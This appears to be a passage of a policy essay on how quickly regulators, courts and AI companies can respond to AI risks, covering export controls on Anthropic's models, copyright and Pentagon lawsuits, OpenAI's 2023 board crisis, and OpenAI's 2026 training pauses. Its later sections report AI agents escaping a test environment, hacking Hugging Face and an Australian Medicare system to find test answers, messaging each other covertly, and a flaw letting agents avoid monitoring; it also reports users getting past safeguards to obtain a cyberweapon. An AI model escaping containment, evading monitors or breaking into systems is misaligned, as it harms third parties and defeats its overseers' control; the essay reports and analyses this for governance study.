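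Commerce's past positions also cast doubt on its authority to issue the order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies concluded from Bureau opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The section cited in the letter also concerns the military intelligence of named countries, while the order covered every foreign national.

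The government could argue that access amounts to release because a rival can distill a model, sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, since the regulations do not treat handing over a compiled program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program. The government could also argue that some of the model's outputs are themselves controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considers the general legal framework plausible but thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

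David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In Anthropic's later tests, every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report.

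Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger, so its tests do not settle the matter. Neither does the government's account, because Commerce did not publish its evidence. When Commerce partly relaxed the order on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", a judgement outsiders also could not check (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

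Courts had little time to examine any of this. A customer, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so the customer could use Fable again regardless of whether its argument was right.

### Users, allies and a negotiated end

Anthropic said the recall affected hundreds of millions of people. The order may have made the problem harder to fix, because it barred foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might be the researchers needed for the repair. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted the foreign employees from the order for Mythos.

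Foreign governments and companies also learned that Washington could, without warning, remove a tool they relied on. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* recalls how US surveillance programmes damaged American technology companies abroad. The Obama administration responded by declassifying documents, appointing independent reviewers and adding safeguards, a process that took far longer than 18 days.

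Commerce ended the controls by negotiating with Anthropic. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. These commitments apply only to Anthropic. During the negotiations, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling the company out, and notes that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing its reasons.

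The government could have acted just as quickly with less secrecy. The regulation that let the Bureau write privately to Anthropic also lets it give the same notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary category in its control list to tell every developer which technical features of a model cause concern. Officials may have had good reason to conceal how the safeguards failed, but they could have published their legal reasoning and the standard they applied without revealing this. The doubt about their authority would have been harder to remove, because that probably requires an act of Congress.

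### "Presidential regulation" and the government's defence

Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, criticise a wider trend in which presidents bypass Congress and the federal agencies to impose sweeping economic rules. A review on Jotwell quotes their definition, in which the president relies on "his own powers" to regulate in ways Congress did not explicitly contemplate. Their examples include tariffs under Trump and rules for AI developers under Biden.

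Meyer and Sitaraman identify three features of this kind of regulation. Its legal basis is the president's own power, under either the Constitution or a broad grant by Congress. Courts review the president's decisions less strictly than those of agencies. The president also has fewer procedures to follow, because the law that generally requires notice and comment does not apply to the office. They conclude that the result is "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary agency rules. Legislators have to compromise with representatives from other places, and agencies have to hear the people affected, but a president can choose whom to consult.

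The June order fits this description imperfectly. Lutnick signed it under his department's regulations, and Meyer and Sitaraman distinguish a president's own rules from those that agencies make at a president's direction. Ramzanali and Lenhart still apply the term to both the order and the request to OpenAI, and the criticisms fit better than the definition does. The government's record on AI exports was unstable. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind Biden-era controls on model weights, saying they stifled innovation. Thirteen months later, it imposed a broader restriction on two models, then dropped it in less than three weeks.

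Meyer and Sitaraman attribute the trend partly to gridlock in Congress, along with expansive theories of presidential power, court decisions that make ambitious agency rules harder to defend, and judges' deference on foreign affairs. If they are right about gridlock, a slow legislature shifts decisions to officials who can act quickly because fewer people can stop them. Part of the damage in this case came from an institution that was fast and poorly checked, whereas the lag argument treats institutions as too slow.

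Sacks defended the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that, he said, had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A rule made at the average pace would have come too late to address a weakness in a model already on sale. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported. Sacks's defence justifies a power to act at once, but it does not explain why the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic's own call for a power to block unsafe models was conditional on a law setting out a fair and transparent process.

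### One company among several

When a regulator delays only one developer, that developer's competitors have even less reason to wait. The June order did this to Anthropic for 18 days, during which its customers could switch to OpenAI's models. The order also punished a company that had shown the government its model before release, which might make other developers less willing to do the same.

Commerce could have avoided this by writing to every frontier developer in the United States. There are few enough that it could have sent all the letters on the same day, and each company would have known that its rivals faced the same delay. The request to OpenAI was a step in that direction, but it came two weeks after the order and was not based on a published standard. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*,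 warned that unexplained orders would make companies "slow-walk new models". Some people might welcome slower releases, but a company that holds back because it fears an order cannot count on its rivals to be equally afraid, so it still has a reason to release first.

The episode did prompt some cooperation. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating failures of model safeguards. The scale would score each failure on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A government could then decide in advance which failures justify a recall and apply the same test to every company. The scale was voluntary and still a draft when Commerce lifted the controls.

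Export controls also govern who may receive a technology, but not whether a company may develop it. About two weeks after the controls ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A licence requirement for foreign customers would not have prevented the attack.

Commerce had even less power over foreign developers. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the result in Amazon's report, came from a Chinese company that Commerce could not order to withdraw it. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download account for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers' models. Lutnick could make Anthropic comply in an evening, but restricting the Chinese models would have required China's agreement.

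## Court cases about AI companies

The June order ended long before a lawsuit normally reaches judgment. American courts often take years to decide a case, but they can issue a temporary order within days to protect one side in the meantime. The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI has gone almost three years without a final judgment, whereas Anthropic obtained a temporary order against the Pentagon in 17 days.

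### Two copyright cases

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 over the models behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the most advanced of which was GPT-4. It accused the companies of copying millions of its articles to train models that sometimes reproduced its text word for word. OpenAI relies on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission, especially if the copier uses the work for a new purpose and does not harm the market for it. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued on 19 August 2024 over pirated books that Anthropic had collected while developing its Claude models.

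| Case | Date | Step | Months since filing | A leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times | 27 December 2023 | The Times sues | 0 | GPT-4 |
| Times | 4 April 2025 | Judge explains why the main claims can proceed | 15 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Times | August 2026 | Judge refuses to let the Times amend a claim against Microsoft | 31 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Bartz | 19 August 2024 | Authors sue | 0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
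| Bartz | 23 June 2025 | Judge rules on fair use | 10 | o3 |
| Bartz | 25 September 2025 | Judge provisionally approves a settlement | 13 | GPT-5 |
| Bartz | 20 July 2026 | Judge gives final approval | 23 | Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in the same month that Judge Sidney Stein explained which of the New York Times's claims against OpenAI could go ahead. In August 2026 he was still ruling on the wording of the claims (Lidgett, 2026, *NYT, Daily News Blocked From Recasting Some AI Claims*). Both sides have asked for summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. On 2 November, publishers who claim rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for that ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). By then, 34 months had passed since the Times sued, enough time for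 8.5 doublings at one every four months.

A late court ruling would still be useful, because the question of whether a company may copy articles to train a model is much the same for GPT-4 and its successors.

Bartz v. Anthropic moved faster. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that keeping more than seven million pirated copies in a "central library" was not. He scheduled a trial for December to decide what Anthropic owed. In August, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. After final approval, the settlement's official website said the first payments should go out the week of 23 November 2026, 27 months after the authors sued.

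The settlement ended the dispute for most of these authors. It does not release claims about what Claude writes, Anthropic's future conduct or books missing from the agreed list, as National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) explains. No appeals court will review Alsup's ruling in this case, so other judges can still disagree with him, as Thubron notes in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*.

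In recent years, the median time from filing to trial in federal civil cases has been roughly three years, according to court statistics, and only about one case in a hundred reaches trial. The Times case is therefore not unusually slow, and Alsup's trial date, about 16 months after filing, was unusually early. A determined judge can evidently halve the usual time without any change in the law.

### Why a judgment takes years

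A court can hear a case only after somebody sues, and in federal court the plaintiff must show an injury of its own. Each side can then demand documents and question witnesses. In the Times case, this has led to a long dispute over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert found only 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample (PayAuthors, 2026, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*). In August, OpenAI was fighting a request for sanctions that could stop it from relying on the sample (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

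This slow process also uncovers facts that a quick decision would miss. A judge deciding the case in January 2024 would probably not have seen the message in which the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive", or the Microsoft data showing that people clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83–93% less often from the Copilot chatbot than from ordinary search. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes lawyers who disagree about how badly this evidence damages the companies' defence.

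The losing side can appeal the judgment, which could easily add another year. Such delays are tolerable when money can repair the harm. If the Times wins in 2028, OpenAI can still pay for articles it copied years earlier. But no payment could undo the release of a deadly virus. A court can help with harm like that only if it acts beforehand, or if the prospect of a judgment makes companies more careful.

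### Anthropic's 17-day injunction

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found it a "significant supply chain risk", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon relied on two statutes that different courts review, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington. It asked for orders suspending the designations while the cases continued.

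On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that suspended both the designation under one statute and Trump's instruction that federal agencies stop using Claude. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear that case quickly.

Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show that:

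- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not make good later;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours it;
- the order is in the public interest.

A judge can apply this test quickly because the order is provisional. She predicts who will win instead of making a final decision, usually relies on written statements instead of a trial, and can lift the order if later evidence shows she was wrong. She can also make the plaintiff put up money to compensate the defendant if the order was a mistake. In Anthropic's case, much of the evidence consisted of the government's own announcements, so nobody had to spend months gathering it.

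The Washington court weighed similar factors and reached the opposite result. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the government's control over its AI supply during a military conflict.

The final rulings conflicted too. On 27 August, the San Francisco court set aside the first designation because the statute requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", a term that did not fit a supplier openly enforcing its contract. On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic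 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

That second ruling took 200 days, which is fast for a full decision. But the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days, by around the start of September, so even a win in Washington would have come after the deadline.

The same test is harder to meet for someone who wants to stop a dangerous AI project. In Winter, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar exercises to protect whales. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. A plaintiff who could prove that a training run had a 5% chance of killing millions of people might therefore fail, even though the expected loss would be enormous. Anthropic did not have this difficulty, because the Pentagon was already excluding it.

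### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

By late November 2026, at least two lawsuits over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents were at an early stage. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September, about eleven weeks after the attack. The group wants an order barring the company from knowingly causing unauthorised access to other people's computers, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

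Hugging Face, which would be the obvious plaintiff, worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach and is not part of LASST's suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST argues that it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. If the judge disagrees, the case could end before anyone examines OpenAI's safety practices.

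California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have this problem because he can sue on the public's behalf. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. If that is true, California had much the same trouble getting facts as the European Commission, even with subpoena powers.

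OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that California's suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on the state's allegations.

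Other legal actions are broader or at an earlier stage. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena over the attack (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. On 12 November, nonprofits sued five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, 2026). Unlike the June order, that suit would restrain several rivals at once, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge to act against a danger that has not yet materialised.

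In 2025, California Governor Newsom signed a law that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. Courts can apply it without waiting for new legislation.

### Liability before any judgment

The threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour years before any judgment. If its managers expect to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to prevent it. On this view, the length of a trial matters little, because the law has already influenced the company's decisions.

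Anthropic's conduct gives this reply some support. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons. In early 2024, months before the authors sued, it hired a former Google executive to obtain books, then bought and scanned millions of printed ones. But it kept the pirated copies. Many AI companies have signed licensing deals with publishers although no final judgment has forced them to. Fear of lawsuits probably explains only part of these deals, since a licence also gives a company a steady supply of new articles.

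Copyright is an unusually favourable example because Congress had set damages in advance, whereas most harm from AI has no preset damages. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion for the 482,000 works in the settlement. Anthropic therefore had good reason to settle for roughly 2% of the maximum, even though it had won on the training question.

The reply works less well for larger or less familiar harms. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $200 million and would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It is worth $1 billion to society, but the developer counts only what it expects to save in damages:

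*expected saving = reduction in the chance of harm × chance of having to pay × amount the company can pay*

| Situation | Expected saving | Does the precaution pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The company would certainly have to pay, and can | 1% × 100% × $100 billion = $1 billion | Yes |
| Unsettled law, with a 10% chance of having to pay | 1% × 10% × $100 billion = $100 million | No |
| Clear law, but the company has only $10 billion | 1% × 100% × $10 billion = $100 million | No |
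| Nobody is left to sue | $0 | No |

The law on harm from AI is unsettled. Victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families are suing OpenAI, which argues that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November 2026 the parties were still disputing whether the claims could go ahead (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Some companies will overestimate their chance of losing such cases and may still be careful, but a developer whose lawyers expect to win has little financial reason to pay for precautions.

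The economist Steven Shavell called the third situation the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Compulsory insurance can reduce it by making more money available and by giving insurers a reason to check a developer's safety. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that destroyed the economy, and insurance doesn't help in the fourth situation.

A faster takeoff would probably make liability a weaker deterrent even if the law stayed the same. A developer that expects to build superintelligence within a year has less to fear from a judgment three years away, because it may expect to be rich enough by then to pay almost any sum, or powerful enough to ignore the court. The lag argument therefore applies to liability too, even though the rules exist in advance.

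One way around this is to make developers pay for smaller incidents that could have become disasters. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages large enough to reflect the catastrophe the company risked. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, but California's suit asks for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI defendants would together owe $400,000. The state could win far more if the court counted each misled customer as a violation, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models would do more to prevent another escape than a $400,000 penalty.

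## OpenAI's board in 2023 and its training pauses in 2026

A company can stop its own project without convincing a judge that harm is likely or winning a majority in a parliament. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive without asking any investors. In July 2026, OpenAI took three days to shut down almost all work on a family of models after tracing a break-in to its own agents. A company can therefore act in time when most legislatures and courts would be too slow. But its decision binds only that company, which can reverse it just as fast.

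### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their legal duty to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not to the investors. Microsoft had reportedly committed $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. A majority of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive, remove other directors and choose new ones.

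On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used that power to dismiss Sam Altman and remove him from the board. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. They also removed the chairman, Greg Brockman, who left the company that day. Their statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Six months later, Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that two executives had complained to directors about Altman in October. The decision therefore probably took several weeks, although the announcement was sudden.

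Altman's supporters reversed his dismissal in just a few days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and the staff understood that the offer included them. By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

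Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

The directors could legally have refused to resign, but they had no legal control over what OpenAI's employees did elsewhere. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers, held rights to its existing technology and was ready to hire its staff. If the directors had stayed, much of the same research would probably have continued at Microsoft, whose board has ordinary duties to shareholders.

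The crisis is weaker evidence about how a board would handle a dangerous model. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. Employees might have sided with the directors if they had seen evidence of danger. But a board that halted a valuable model would also threaten its employees' shares, and a competitor could make those employees the same kind of offer.

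Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors. That May, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, which at first included Altman, and in September made it independent of management. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee has four members and can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight part of their agreements with the company. OpenAI would therefore find it harder to abolish the committee than to drop an ordinary policy.

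### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026, an incident involving models still inside the company tested these arrangements. OpenAI was measuring how well several of these models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the activity.

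| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity by agents, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
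| 20 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 20 September | Another research model gains limited internet access, and a wider pause begins |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 23 October | OpenAI discloses that it has resumed |

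OpenAI moved fast once it knew what had happened. According to its technical report, it told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the whole family of research models, except for one little-used version that it found on 29 July. Awkwardly, the report also shows that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

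The company had already missed several chances to act. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that staff traced an alert on 27 June to agents in a test. On 5 July, responders found a much more serious problem and took the affected service offline the same day. But the leaders in charge of that response did not know about the agents' message board or what the messages meant. They allowed testing to resume two days later, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

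The response window was two weeks counting from the June alert, and more than six weeks counting from the observations in late May. OpenAI needed less than a day to shut down a service on 5 July, so it could have acted well within either window. The delay was all in the notice stage. The people able to stop the tests lacked information that another team at the company had.

Haste may have made this worse. With two weeks for the review instead of two days, staff might have connected the May observations with the July outage. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, which carries a Reuters report, OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models as competition intensified, often running several evaluations at once, and employees struggled to keep up with the data. A company can make decisions within hours and still fall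 behind its own AI systems, because people need time to read what the systems have been doing.

### Two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model earns rewards for good results. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

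The pause covered only part of the company. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued. Reuters asked when the two weeks had begun and got no answer. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days earlier, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised to slow the growth of capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up.

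OpenAI's new rule on alerts may turn out to be more useful than the pause. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, a test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it. Like the hazardous-waste bans, the rule is an advance commitment that works by default, but Congress had put those bans into law, whereas OpenAI can rewrite its rule whenever it likes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

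On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* reported that the company would restart only after adding safeguards and expected it might have to "hit pause" again.

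That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have believed that the pause was still in force.

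Outsiders also could not easily judge whether the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published findings from a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

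In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). This decision was separate from the training pause, so the restart of training on 1 October did not reverse it.

### What the safety committee did

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on its new security controls and their effects. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the committee. The August announcement of the first pause does not mention the committee. Management therefore appears to have decided on the pauses while the committee monitored the situation, though committee members may have pressed for them in private.

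The committee's best-known power, its veto over releases, would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was only testing the models. The EU's AI Act may have the same gap, but OpenAI could close its own without waiting for a court by requiring the committee's approval before staff test a highly capable model with its safeguards switched off. Kolter and his three colleagues would then need to know about such tests in advance. In June and July, even the company's own incident leaders did not fully know about them beforehand.

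### Eighty-four days in Australia

A developer can stop a model more easily than it can find out what the model has already done. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the government went 84 days without knowing.

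Those 84 days include two delays. OpenAI didn't know about the access for the first 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August it found out, and then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Under a seven-day reporting deadline like the one in Senator Moran's bill, the government would have heard 3 to 33 days sooner, but still at least 51 days after the access. A reporting deadline can't shorten the time before the developer finds out, so better monitoring would probably have saved more time in this case than a stricter deadline.

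OpenAI's monitoring may have improved since. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and test procedures that the company had since dropped. He said that OpenAI now monitors every training run. These changes did not prevent the September escape, but the pause began the same day, whereas in July OpenAI had noticed the break-in eight days after it started. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A full count was slow to emerge, as the AI Office also found when it questioned developers.

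### Letters from Congress and demands from the FTC

The first step in Congress came on 31 July, 18 days after the break-in ended and ten days after OpenAI admitted its role. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were worried that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect them in real time.

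On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, led 28 members of Congress in asking for the logs of what the agents had done, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, largely by pointing to what it and its outside reviewers had already published. Casar's office later published his answer, in which he called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI still hadn't released the logs.

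The Senate followed in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter dated 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 detailed questions, set a deadline of 1 October and called it "reckless" for OpenAI to have kept testing after detecting rogue behaviour. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about the models. OpenAI referred both senators to its published report.

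The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, began an inquiry over the summer, and an official confirmed it at the end of September. On 14 October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). This was a stronger step than the letters from members of Congress, because a company can decline such a request far more easily than a subpoena. But it came three months after the break-in, and by then OpenAI had paused and restarted training twice.

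These steps were quick for government. None restricted a model or was meant to, because officials were still trying to establish the facts. During the same three months, only people who worked for OpenAI or had been invited in by it decided whether its training was safe enough to continue.

### The price of pausing alone

OpenAI's pauses did not stop other developers. Axios noted that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI's board could not have prevented those incidents even if it had closed the company.

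A pause also sets back the company that makes it. OpenAI said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Chen said the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety. This is one former employee's opinion, given in protest, but it fits the companies' incentives.

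If a company pauses alone and progress continues at one doubling every four months, a rival that keeps going would improve by only about 6% on that measure in 11 days, but 2.8-fold in six months. OpenAI's willingness to stop for 11 days is therefore weak evidence that it would stop for six months. The short pauses also required little sacrifice, particularly because OpenAI kept its products on sale.

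How much a developer loses by pausing alone depends on how fast AI is improving. If the doubling time fell from four months to two weeks, a rival would improve by about 70% during the same 11-day pause. A developer could still pause within hours, but it would lose much more by doing so alone. This supports the lag argument for a reason that has little to do with slow institutions. A faster takeoff can make coordination fail even among companies that decide quickly, because they fall further behind with each day they wait.

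Better evidence of danger could have the opposite effect. A developer that believed its next training run might well destroy the company along with everyone else would have a strong reason to stop, whatever its rivals did. The summer's incidents were serious but survivable, and each developer could believe it would handle the next one better.

### Anthropic's changed commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. A rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

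There is a reasonable case for the change. If Anthropic is level with two less careful developers and stops alone, those developers will still build the world's most capable models at about the same time. Anthropic would also lose customers, researchers and influence over regulation. But a pause by a company with a large lead can delay the most capable models by as long as the lead lasts.

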